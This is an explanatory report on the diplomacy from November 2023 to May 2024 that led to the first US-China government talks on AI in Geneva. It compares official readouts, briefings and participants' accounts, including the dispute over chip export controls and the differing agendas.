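# How the United States and China prepared their first government talks on AI, January to May 2024

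## What did Biden and Xi agree on AI at Woodside, and what did they leave open?

On 14 May 2024 officials of the United States and China met in Geneva for the first talks between their two governments on artificial intelligence (AI). Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had promised such talks on 15 November 2023, when they met at a country estate in Woodside, California. They settled little beyond that promise. Diplomats and White House staff had to find a date, agree on subjects and choose who would go, and they did most of this in private. Neither government has published minutes of the preparations or of the talks. Outsiders know about them from official statements, press calls with unnamed officials, and a few participants' recollections.

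The Woodside summit (Chinese texts call it the San Francisco meeting) took place alongside a gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders. Biden and Xi had met in person only once before during Biden's presidency, and relations had been bad for more than a year. China broke off several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. When a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in February 2023, Xi would not take a call from Biden, according to *US-China Relations* (Gupta, 2024).

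AI was a new topic between Biden and Xi, but both governments were already working on it. Biden had signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that autumn, and both countries had sent delegations to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two weeks before Woodside. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023), held before the meeting on 9 November, a reporter asked whether AI, fentanyl and Americans detained in China would come up, and an official said it was possible that all three would. The officials also played down the prospect of many concrete results, such as a joint statement or an agreement.

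### Two wordings of one promise

After a diplomatic meeting, each government usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI. According to it, the leaders agreed that their countries had to deal with "the risks of advanced AI systems" and should hold government talks to make AI safer. "Advanced AI systems" is the American term for the most capable AI models.

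The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) reports that the presidents agreed to strengthen dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI", but does not state the purpose of the talks or which aspects of AI they would cover. It never uses the words "risk" or "safety" in connection with AI. In the ministry's account, Xi named AI, along with climate change, as an emerging field in which the two countries have common interests, and Biden offered closer cooperation on AI.

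Other official Chinese accounts of the summit use the verb "establish" for the AI talks, which this readout does not. Liu and Tan, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua, report that the presidents agreed to 建立人工智能政府间对话, "establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI". The verb implies something meant to last, whereas a single meeting would satisfy the American sentence. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) uses the same verb in English. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also used it when he listed the summit's outcomes for reporters, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). He placed the AI talks under "global governance", next to climate, and separate from military and security matters.

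Biden described the agreement more loosely that evening. In the White House's *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), he told reporters that the two sides would "get our experts together to discuss risk and safety issues". His wording also covers risks, but it refers to experts instead of envoys.

These versions don't contradict each other, but some allow a broader agenda than others. The Chinese wording would have allowed a Chinese envoy in Geneva to discuss joint research or access to American chips, while the American wording would not. This is an inference from the texts; neither government said at the time what its wording excluded.

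### What readouts and briefings can prove

A readout is good evidence of what a government was willing to be seen agreeing to, but much weaker evidence of what was discussed, because each side's drafters keep what suits them. The Chinese ministry reported that Biden reaffirmed five commitments, including that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence, but the White House left out that list. The ministry, in turn, did not mention that Biden raised human rights in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, as the White House reported. An item missing from one readout, or even both, may therefore still have come up in the meeting.

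The two governments' English accounts of the meeting share whole phrases on climate, passenger flights and the general principles of the relationship, which suggests that diplomats had agreed on the wording in advance. On AI they share little more than the words "government talks", so the agreement probably went no further than holding them.

In a background briefing, officials speak to the press on condition of anonymity. The moderator of the 9 November call told reporters to attribute everything to "senior administration officials" and gave the speakers' names for awareness only. Such calls are often the best source for dates and numbers that a readout omits, and the White House published transcripts of the relevant ones. But they give one government's version, and readers cannot tell which official is speaking or how close that person was to the events. When the officials discuss future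 events, they are describing plans, which may not be carried out.

Leaks deserve even less trust. Days before the summit, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, by Patrick, Magnier and Wang in the South China Morning Post, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the presidents would renounce AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Neither readout contained such a pledge. An American ambassador had already told reporters that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023).

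### The other two promises, and the gaps in this one

Biden announced three results at his news conference, with AI last. The first was cooperation against the drug trade, above all against the chemicals used to make fentanyl. The second was the return of direct contact between the two militaries. Both came with specific arrangements. The two governments would set up a joint working group on drugs. In exchange for China's action against chemical suppliers, the US Commerce Department took a Chinese police forensic institute off its trade blacklist the day after the summit, as Gupta reports. The readouts listed the military forums that would resume, including maritime safety talks held regularly from 1998 until 2022, and added telephone calls between theater commanders. Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, pointed out that none of these military channels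 was new.

That made them quick to restart. The two countries' top generals spoke by video on 21 December, defense officials held their policy talks in early January, and the drugs working group was due to begin on 30 January. There was no suspended AI forum to revive. Both governments also listed the fields on which their officials would regularly consult, from finance and arms control to disability issues, and neither list includes AI.

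Kardon's colleague Matt Sheehan called the AI promise a "modest deliverable" in Huang, Kardon and Sheehan (2023), in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting*, and noted that its form and substance were unclear. The presidents had left these points undecided, at least in public:

- the date, for which neither readout gave even a season;
- the place;
- the rank of the envoys, since "experts" could mean anyone from a laboratory scientist to a deputy minister;
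- the ministries that would lead on each side;
- the subject matter, beyond "risks" in the American text and "AI" in the Chinese one.

Choosing which ministries would handle the talks was difficult, particularly in Beijing, where Sheehan described a rivalry between the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The Cyberspace Administration wrote most of the country's AI rules and was the lead author of Xi's governance initiative, but the Ministry of Science and Technology led the delegation to Bletchley Park. The two bodies had different skills and concerns, so choosing one of them, or a third ministry, would shape what the Chinese side could usefully discuss.

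The largest gap in subject matter concerned weapons. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a research organization, told Breaking Defense before the summit that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in the command of nuclear weapons. The New York Times, as quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, reported that the presidents set up no formal discussions on this at Woodside and that Biden's aides expected his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, to keep raising it with Wang Yi. Two months later, Gupta nevertheless wrote that the presidents had agreed on a working group whose aim was to keep unsupervised AI out of the command of critical weapons. Neither readout mentions such a group or aim, though Gupta may have had other information.

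### The chip controls

The talks took place amid a dispute over chips. Developers need large numbers of specialized chips to train and run powerful AI models, and the best of these chips depend on American technology. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them. On 17 October 2023, four weeks before Woodside, it tightened these export controls by covering more kinds of equipment, rewriting the technical thresholds so that suppliers could not design around them, and extending the rules to more destinations. The same day it blacklisted Chinese AI chip designers, including Biren Technology. American officials called the policy "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies with military uses. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) explains that the Chinese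 government thinks the restrictions cover far too much. At Woodside, Xi told Biden that stifling China's technology was a way to contain the country and deny its people their right to development.

The controls gave each side a reason to suspect the other's interest in AI talks. Two days before the summit, the newsletter writer Bill Bishop reported that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls", according to Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks*. Chinese officials had seen Washington cut off their chips and then propose talks about the dangers of the models that such chips make possible. Sullivan recalled in an interview for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that they tended to regard any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Before the Geneva talks, the two sides also disputed whether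 the controls could be discussed at all.

### Unofficial talks before 2024

The governments could draw on years of unofficial discussions about military AI between American and Chinese experts, often academics and retired officials. Diplomats call these Track 2 talks, as opposed to Track 1 talks between governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run one such series on AI and national security since about 2019. R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants can try out ideas that serving officials have no time to develop, and that both governments can disown the results.

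Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined another Track 2 series around 2020. He told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*) that the two sides had at first misunderstood each other because the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently, and that they realized this only after both had written down their definitions. The group also played through scenarios, including one in which a weapon kills a foreign pilot because its algorithm has gone wrong, and the country responsible has to convince the other that it was an accident. The players concluded that nobody would believe it without a great deal of earlier work on testing and transparency. An American colleague said this was an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who saw that general principles would not be enough.

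An anonymous participant went further, telling DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the summit's results without Track 2 talks, which had made officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend the subject to their leaders. That is plausible, since former officials do brief their old colleagues. But the participant has a stake in such talks, and neither government's published account of the summit confirms the claim. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) values these meetings but says they cannot replace direct talks between governments.

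### Sullivan, Wang, Blinken and the strategic channel

Three men managed the relationship below the presidents. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, headed the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy from the White House. He had advised Biden when Biden was vice president, and he was a leading author of the technology restrictions, according to The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). Beijing thus associated the chip controls with the same official who would press it to talk about AI risk. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, ran American diplomacy. In June 2023 he became the first member of Biden's cabinet to visit China that year.

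Wang Yi dealt with both Blinken and Sullivan because he held two posts. He was Blinken's counterpart as foreign minister, and he dealt with Sullivan as a Politburo member and director of the Office of the Central Commission for Foreign Affairs, the Communist Party's foreign policy body.

Sullivan's meetings with Wang, and earlier with Yang Jiechi, Wang's predecessor in his party post, formed what the White House called a "strategic channel of communication" in its readout of the October 2023 meeting, quoted by the South China Morning Post. The meetings were deliberately low-key. In a White House background briefing in late January 2024, an official counted eight under Biden, four with Yang and four with Wang. Each lasted two days, which the official said left time to discuss substance in depth. Wang and Sullivan met in Vienna in May 2023, three months after the balloon, and Gupta credits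 that meeting with getting relations moving again. They met again in Malta in September and in Washington in October, where they prepared the summit. Their fourth meeting, in Bangkok, ended just before the briefing. It took about twelve hours, and its agenda included the AI talks.

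## How did the contacts from January to May 2024 produce a date?

### Bangkok and the promise of spring

The Bangkok meeting on 26–27 January was the first high-level meeting since Woodside, and it narrowed the timing of the AI talks to the spring. According to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan’s Meeting with Chinese Communist Party*, Sullivan and Wang discussed "next steps towards" a dialogue on AI in the spring. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Holds Meetings with U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024), they agreed to hold the first meeting of an intergovernmental "dialogue mechanism" on AI that spring. Only the Chinese account presented the talks as already agreed and implied that further meetings would follow.

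The Chinese and American accounts differ less than their wording suggests. The Chinese text uses a single "agreed" for a long list of items, from regular contact between the presidents to cultural exchanges, so the drafters probably did not pick the verb with AI in mind. The ministry also expected the drugs working group to start "in the near future", while the White House gave the date, 30 January. On the White House background call that Saturday, an official expected the AI talks "sometime in the spring" but had no date yet.

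Three days later Sullivan described the meeting under his own name, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S.-China Relations*, a public event in Washington. Asked what had come out of Bangkok, he put AI first. The point had been to "kind of fix the launch of this AI dialogue", he said, which would get going in the spring, and the two sides had "talked through what the elements of that would look like". This is close to the Chinese version. It is also the best evidence that he and Wang discussed more than the timing, though he did not say what the elements were. Nobody has said how much of the twelve hours went on them. (Magnier, in *China-US talks in Bangkok yield ‘useful’ discussions on Taiwan, other issues*, reported only nine hours of talks.)

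Sullivan was less keen on mechanisms. He told the same audience that Washington did not plan to bring back the "now-outdated structures and mechanisms" of an earlier period. It wanted a small number of working-level consultations that produced results, as he thought the drugs group did. He was speaking about the whole relationship, but the remark may explain why the American readout avoids the Chinese ministry's word "mechanism".

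The technology dispute continued during these contacts. In Bangkok Wang complained that countries were stretching the idea of national security to hold back others' development, and Sullivan told his Washington audience to expect further updates to the chip controls. On 29 January, two days after the Bangkok meeting, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to alert the government when foreign customers used it to train the most powerful AI models (Gupta 2024, *Ties Stabilize While Negative Undercurrents Deepen*).

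### From "spring" to "the coming weeks"

Blinken and Wang met on 16 February at the Munich Security Conference. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Secretary of State Antony J. Blinken* (2024), both sides agreed to keep promoting dialogue on foreign policy, Asia-Pacific affairs, maritime affairs and AI. The State Department's *Secretary Blinken’s Meeting with People’s Republic of China Director* (2024) mentions drugs and military contacts but not AI. The only evidence that AI came up in Munich is therefore the Chinese account, which adds nothing about when the AI talks would take place.

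The next sign of progress came on the evening of 1 April, when the White House held a background call to preview Biden and Xi's first telephone conversation since July 2022. An unnamed American official said on the background call that the United States was working towards an AI dialogue with China "in the coming weeks", and repeated the phrase a moment later. The official also pointed out that both countries, along with more than 120 others, had co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI on 21 March.

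The official added that reporters should not expect new results from the presidents' conversation, because it was a "check-in" on what they had agreed at Woodside. Before Biden and Xi spoke, American officials had thus narrowed the forecast for the talks from a season to a matter of weeks. Someone must have worked on the timing in February and March, but neither government has said who, or through which channel.

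Biden and Xi talked the next morning. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Call with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "reviewed and encouraged progress" on the Woodside subjects, including "talks to address AI-related risks". The Chinese readout, *Xi, Biden hold phone talks* (Xinhua, 2024), adds that they told their teams to carry out "dialogue and cooperation" on drugs, AI and climate. As at Woodside, the American text refers to risks where the Chinese one refers to cooperation. Neither readout gives a date for the AI talks. If the Chinese account is right, though, the negotiators now had new orders from both presidents, and the American briefer had called contact between the leaders "so very critical in the Chinese system".

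In the same conversation, Xi said that American measures against Chinese trade and technology were creating risks instead of reducing them, and that China would not "sit back and watch" if Washington insisted on containing its high-tech development. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had revised its chip rules again, according to Gupta. Biden said he would keep acting to stop advanced American technology from undermining US security. Both governments still listed the AI talks among the things that were going well.

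In mid-April two American officials travelled to Beijing: Daniel Kritenbrink, who ran East Asian affairs at the State Department, and Sarah Beran, the NSC's senior director for China. Zhao's *Senior US diplomats hold ‘frank and constructive’ talks with Chinese officials* places the trip ahead of an expected visit by Blinken, and preparing for that visit would have been an ordinary part of their job. They met Yang Tao, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's director-general for North America, who led China's delegation in Geneva a month later. They may well have discussed the AI talks with him, but this is a guess. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2024) readout covers Ukraine, the Middle East, Korea, Taiwan, trade, and science and technology, and does not mention AI.

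### Blinken's visit, 24–26 April

Before Blinken left Washington, the State Department's spokesman, Miller (2024), listed AI in *Secretary Blinken’s Trip to the People’s Republic of China* among the Woodside commitments that Blinken would follow up. Blinken took Nathaniel Fick, the department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, and its assistant secretary for narcotics. Gupta infers from their presence that AI and drugs were Blinken's priorities.

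On 26 April Blinken spent five and a half hours with Wang in Beijing, according to DW's *US and China should be 'partners,' Xi tells Blinken*, and later saw Xi. "Earlier today," he said at a press conference that evening, "we agreed to hold the first U.S.-PRC talks on artificial intelligence", which would take place in the coming weeks, according to U.S. Mission China's transcript, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at a Press Availability* (2024). This sounds like a decision made that day, and some reporters took it that way. The Washington Examiner's *US and China to launch AI dialogue ‘in the coming weeks’* (2024) reported that Xi had agreed to launch the dialogue after meeting Blinken.

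Earlier statements suggest that the decision was already made. The presidents had promised the talks in November, and Sullivan and Wang had agreed in January to hold them in the spring. The White House official had said "in the coming weeks" 25 days before Blinken did. In its readout of the day, the State Department (2024) did not present the agreement as new. It wrote that Blinken and Wang "discussed next steps" on a range of existing commitments, including the AI talks.

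China presented the results as a "five-point consensus", a format the American readout did not use. The third point, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach five-point consensus at Beijing meeting* (2024), begins with AI. In it, the two sides "announced that they would hold the first meeting" of the intergovernmental dialogue, whereas the first two points use the word "agreed". The second point also names AI, as a field for cooperation alongside drug control and climate change. Neither point gives a date or season for the meeting, although the ministry had committed in January to holding it in the spring.

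The visit therefore mainly confirmed the talks and let both governments announce them on the same day. Blinken and Wang may also have settled a practical detail, such as the day or the city, which would make Blinken's "earlier today" literally true. No published account confirms this, and Blinken mentioned neither the day nor the city in his opening statement.

Much of the rest of the visit was hostile. Blinken said Russia would struggle to sustain its war in Ukraine without Chinese machine tools and microelectronics, and that "if China does not address this problem, we will". According to Gupta, Blinken threatened Chinese banks with secondary sanctions, which punish foreign companies for dealing with people or companies the United States has sanctioned. After he left, the Treasury sanctioned several Chinese and Hong Kong suppliers, but no banks.

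Blinken accused China of flooding world markets with solar panels, electric vehicles and batteries. On the same day, China's legislature authorized retaliatory tariffs. Biden had just signed a law that would ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. Taiwan was due to inaugurate a new president in May, and Blinken and Wang each restated their government's position on the island. Wang said the "negative factors" in the relationship were "still increasing and building", DW reported.

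The dispute closest to AI was again over chips. Wang Wenbin, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that day that American policy was "not de-risking but risk-building". Blinken answered such complaints in a radio interview, quoted by the Washington Examiner, saying that China could still buy the vast majority of chips. He pointed to a new laptop from the Chinese company Huawei that contained an Intel processor.

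None of this stopped the AI talks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Blinken warns China over dual-use sales to Russia* reports that Blinken praised progress on them during the same trip. One likely reason is that the talks required little of either side, since Blinken had promised only that the two governments would share their views. Both governments also listed AI under cooperation in their summaries, separately from the disputes. China had cancelled whole sets of talks over Taiwan in August 2022 and could have done the same here, but it never publicly threatened to.

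### The announcements of 10–13 May

The date and place became public shortly before the talks. On Friday 10 May, NSC officials held a press call about the meeting, which would take place in Geneva on 14 May, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Both governments formally announced the meeting on Monday, the day before it took place. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) named the two officials who would lead the US delegation. China's foreign ministry, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), again called the meeting the first of its kind and described its subject somewhat more broadly. Both governments traced the talks to the November summit, and neither mentioned Blinken's visit.

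It isn't known when the two sides chose 14 May for the talks. Blinken gave reporters no date on 26 April and the NSC had one on 10 May, but the two sides could have agreed on it well before announcing it. *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*, an Associated Press story carried by Value the Markets, found no clear reason for the choice of Geneva. It noted that the city is a hub for diplomacy and that a United Nations agency would hold its "AI for Good" conference there later in the month, but it did not link the conference to the talks.

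### Drugs and military contacts moved faster

Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) described the Geneva meeting as a sign of progress on all three Woodside promises. The two promises that did not concern AI had led to meetings much sooner. The dates below come from the White House briefings, the May announcements and Gupta's chronology.

| Contact | Date | Days after Woodside |
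|---|---|---|
| Video call between the top generals | 21 December 2023 | 36 |
| Defense policy talks | 8–9 January 2024 | 54 |
| Counternarcotics working group | 30 January | 76 |
| Maritime safety talks between the militaries | 3–4 April | 140 |
| Video call between the defense ministers | 16 April | 153 |
| AI talks | 14 May | 181 |

The AI talks took more than twice as long to begin as the drug talks, including 18 days after Blinken's announcement. The maritime safety talks are the closest comparison, because the American briefer in January had forecast both these and the AI talks for the spring. The naval and air officers met 41 days before the AI envoys. The telephone calls between theater commanders, which the presidents had also promised, took longer than the AI talks. On 1 April the White House still expected the calls "in the coming months".

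The drugs group had also got further than the AI envoys by then. At its January meeting the two sides agreed to clamp down on Chinese exports of pill presses, which traffickers use to make counterfeit tablets containing fentanyl, and to share ways of closing money-laundering loopholes. In April they were planning a meeting of senior officials. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) described the AI envoys' upcoming meeting in Geneva as an opening exchange of views.

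Neither government has explained the slower pace in any published statement on these contacts. Reporters on the background calls of 27 January and 1 April asked about fentanyl, Iran, North Korea and fighter jets, but not about AI.

Part of the explanation is probably that the drugs group and the military forums were being restarted, whereas officials had to set up the AI meeting from scratch and, in Beijing, choose among rival ministries. The drugs group also had earlier work to build on, since China had already warned its chemical companies about the trade.

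The two governments also wanted to discuss different things. Gupta wrote in May 2024 that structuring the talks would "not be easy", because Washington wanted to discuss controls on the riskiest models and Beijing wanted to discuss developing AI together. He also did not see who could represent either side on military AI. He presented these as difficulties for the coming talks in Geneva, not as causes of the delay.

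When Sullivan and Wang met in January, they agreed to hold the talks in the spring. The talks took place on 14 May, so "delay" may be too strong a word.

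## What was to be discussed, and what was kept off the table?

American and Chinese officials discussed an agenda several times between the Woodside summit and May 2024, according to *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (Han, 2024). Neither government published the agenda they settled on. Outsiders know it mainly from the White House's background briefing of 10 May and a short announcement from Beijing three days later.

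### The American scope

On the 10 May call, a senior administration official told reporters that the talks would concentrate on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems". Each side would explain how it handled AI risks at home and how it saw international governance, Han reported. The Americans planned to describe the voluntary commitments they had obtained from leading companies and the safety tests they required, according to Keaten. Eva Dou of the Washington Post quoted an official as saying that Washington was also "focused on how both sides define risk and safety".

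The official was more precise about what the talks would not include: deliverables, a joint statement, or the promotion of technical collaboration or joint research on the most advanced models. The official also said that America's "technology protection policies" were "not up for negotiation", Nextgov reported. That phrase certainly covered the export controls on chips, and probably also the limits on American investment in Chinese AI that Biden had ordered the previous August.

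The official added that it was still worth "opening a channel for communication on these issues". Han took "these issues" to mean the technology policies, though the official may have meant AI risk in general. If Han was right, the Americans were refusing to bargain over the controls but were willing to hear complaints about them. The official also said on the call that the meeting was a chance for both sides to communicate their "respective areas of concern", which supports Han's reading.

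Another official said Washington wanted the talks, despite the many exclusions, partly because it was competing with China to shape the rules for AI. The United States would have more credibility with the rest of the world, the official said, if other governments saw it "engaging seriously" with China on safety.

The officials were vague about military uses. Nextgov reported that the delegates would discuss AI's possible roles in military and national security work. The Americans also intended to complain that China was deploying AI in civilian and military sectors in ways that undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that when a reporter asked whether nuclear weapons would have priority, the official expected "the full range of risks" to come up but would not give specifics. The official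 also declined to say how likely a joint nuclear pledge was, Radio Free Asia reported. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that he did not expect the envoys to discuss military matters in depth.

Election interference was a sensitive subject six months before an American presidential election. AFP's *US to raise concerns at first China AI talks* (2024) reported that it was not specifically on the agenda, but Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* reported that an official said it could come up.

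### The Chinese scope

In an announcement that Xinhua carried on 13 May, China's foreign ministry said that, "as agreed by the two sides", the talks would cover "the technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern".

The American official had used nearly the same terms three days earlier, speaking of technical risks, international governance and respective areas of concern. Most likely, the negotiators had agreed on an agenda with these three headings and both governments were paraphrasing it. On the record, the White House mentioned only risks.

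The table below compares how each government described the subject over time. The January entries come from the readouts of the Bangkok meeting, the April entries from the readouts of the presidents' phone call, and the May entries from the 13 May announcements.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| January | A dialogue on AI | An intergovernmental dialogue mechanism on AI |
| April | Talks to address AI-related risks | Dialogue and cooperation on AI |
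| May | Each government's view of the risks of advanced AI systems, and its response to them | Technological risks of AI, global governance and other issues of respective concern |

By May the Chinese description had moved closer to the American one. It included risks, which the ministry had left out of its account of Woodside, and it no longer mentioned cooperation. But it still did not limit the subject to advanced systems, and its last item, "issues of respective concern", could cover almost anything. That wording lets either side raise a subject without the other having to accept it as a joint topic.

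Zhao told Han that China expected to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI governance even if the Americans refused to develop AI with it, and that it wanted to present itself as a responsible power.

### What outside experts proposed

Several researchers had published suggestions for the agenda, and some of them foresaw the dispute over chips. In January Graham Webster and Ryan Hass warned, in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, that "AI" had no specific meaning in many US-China discussions. It could refer to self-driving cars, face-swapping apps or a robot apocalypse, so officials would have to pick particular problems. Webster and Hass suggested these:

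- military AI, beginning with shared expectations about testing systems before use and an understanding that only humans make nuclear launch decisions;
- ways to share data on climate or disease without exposing sensitive information;
- compatible methods of labelling AI-generated content.

They considered any attempt to settle the export controls in this channel a "nonstarter". They also advised the Americans not to use it to condemn Chinese surveillance, even if the criticism was justified.

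*A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024) was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the day after Blinken announced the talks in Beijing. It treated these complaints as unavoidable and advised both sides to get through them quickly, then turn to standards for testing and evaluating AI. The two sides would be able to discuss these standards more frankly because they mostly concern civilian products.

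Other proposals focused on dangers the two countries share. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, which drew on the Track 2 talks with Tsinghua University, suggested discussing AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, dams and power grids, and the use of AI to develop dangerous pathogens. It also asked which channel the governments should use if a deepfake video made in one country began to spread in the other. Heslop and Keep's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue* proposed starting with tools that could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons. These proposals overlapped with the White House's concerns, which, according to Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like* (2024), included cyberattacks, misinformation and weapons development by terrorists and rogue states. It is unknown whether the negotiators drew on any of the proposals.

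### What each side raised in Geneva

The envoys talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). The next day each government published its own summary.

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says the Americans stressed the need for safe, secure and trustworthy AI and its benefits for developing and developed countries. They also raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant.

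The Chinese foreign ministry released its readout on social media, and the website Geopolitechs published the text with a translation. According to the readout, the Chinese delegation called for the United Nations to take the lead in governing AI and stated a "stern" position on American 限制打压, "restrictions and suppression", on AI. Both sides also described what they were doing to help AI contribute to economic and social development, a subject closer to China's earlier talk of cooperation than to the American focus on risk.

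Each government reported its own complaint and left out the other's, which supports the idea that the agenda was broad enough for each side to bring its own subject. The Chinese complaint about chips and the American complaint about misuse both fitted within the agreed terms, which covered "issues of respective concern". It is less clear whether the negotiators left the agenda broad on purpose or could not agree on anything narrower.

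Four people who attended the meeting later described it more harshly than either readout did, in interviews for the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, published in May 2026. They recalled that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and was soon disappointed. They said the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls.

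The article does not give the four attendees' nationalities, but their account follows the American delegation's experience, and the article quotes no Chinese official. The "high hopes" are also hard to reconcile with the briefing of 10 May, when officials expected no results. The delegates may have hoped for a serious conversation rather than a document. They are unlikely to have been surprised that chips came up, since Webster and Hass had warned of it in January. They may have been disappointed mainly by how much of the seven hours the dispute took up, but nobody has published a breakdown.

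Sullivan, who did not attend the meeting, gave a more favorable account of it in January 2026. He wrote that it produced no significant results but that the two sides identified "critical areas of risk" for further work. Neither readout lists any such areas.

### Chips for safety

The complaint about export controls raised the possibility of a trade in which the United States would relax its restrictions on advanced chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, calls this "chips for safety" and says it was rejected in 2024. He does not say who suggested it or whether anyone made a formal offer, and neither Geneva readout mentions one. The American refusal is documented only by the official's general statement on 10 May, which ruled out negotiating over technology protection.

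Such a trade would have appealed to Beijing because Chinese companies and officials consider the controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's NSC, explains the American objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. Washington would be helping China catch up in return for promises it could not verify. The idea was still unpopular in Washington two years later. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) favored new talks but advised keeping export controls and access to American models off the table.

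The Chinese also had reason to expect further restrictions. Shortly before the meeting, Reuters reported that the Biden administration was planning to protect the most advanced American AI models, not just chips, from China and Russia.

### Bad faith, or different priorities?

McGuire sees the Geneva meeting as proof that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. In his account, American technical experts set out the greatest shared risks, and Chinese diplomats responded with complaints about chips. He was well placed to know what happened, but he is also arguing for much tighter export controls. Even a government that took safety seriously would probably complain about the controls at any meeting on AI if it considered them unjust.

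Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang had a real "conviction" that the technology required some form of cooperation, and that they authorized the talks on that basis. But they felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. He told PBS in *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that he and his Chinese counterpart had jointly prepared the proposal for talks on AI risk that went to the two presidents. His memory isn't exact, since he placed the Geneva meeting in the summer, but by his account Beijing had helped choose the subject that its delegation later dismissed.

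He offers two reasons for the Chinese reaction. One is that Beijing was less concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a human can. China was deploying AI across its economy, so the danger of losing control of an extremely capable system seemed abstract to its officials. The other is suspicion of American proposals to limit a capability, which Sullivan said Beijing tends to see as a trap. He was describing officials who did not separate safety from the chip controls.

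China's statements support this, including Wang's complaint in Bangkok about stretching the idea of national security. Beijing has repeatedly described American technology sanctions as the product of a "cold war mentality", according to Magnier. Kimmel reports in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that Chinese state media were still accusing Washington in 2026 of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The complaint in Geneva therefore matched what Chinese officials had been saying for months, and it need not have been a tactic to avoid discussing risk.

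Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, told the Los Angeles Times that he doubted Chinese claims to have no interest in AGI and to be ignorant of its risks. He did not think China had chosen to fall behind. He said that the heads of its top AI laboratories had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and that many Chinese technologists had despaired when they saw Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic. If he is right, the Chinese delegation may have been exaggerating its indifference. The same article describes a pattern in earlier negotiations of Beijing winning concessions by saying it was behind.

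But Remler's examples concern engineers and company leaders in 2026, whereas Sullivan was describing the political leadership in 2024. The laboratories could have wanted to build the most powerful models while the officials in Geneva thought losing control of one was a remote problem. Singer's explanation, that the two sides "expected to have different conversations", fits the evidence without assuming bad faith. The delegations made the mismatch worse, because the Americans brought technical experts and the Chinese brought mostly foreign policy officials.

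### Human control of nuclear weapons

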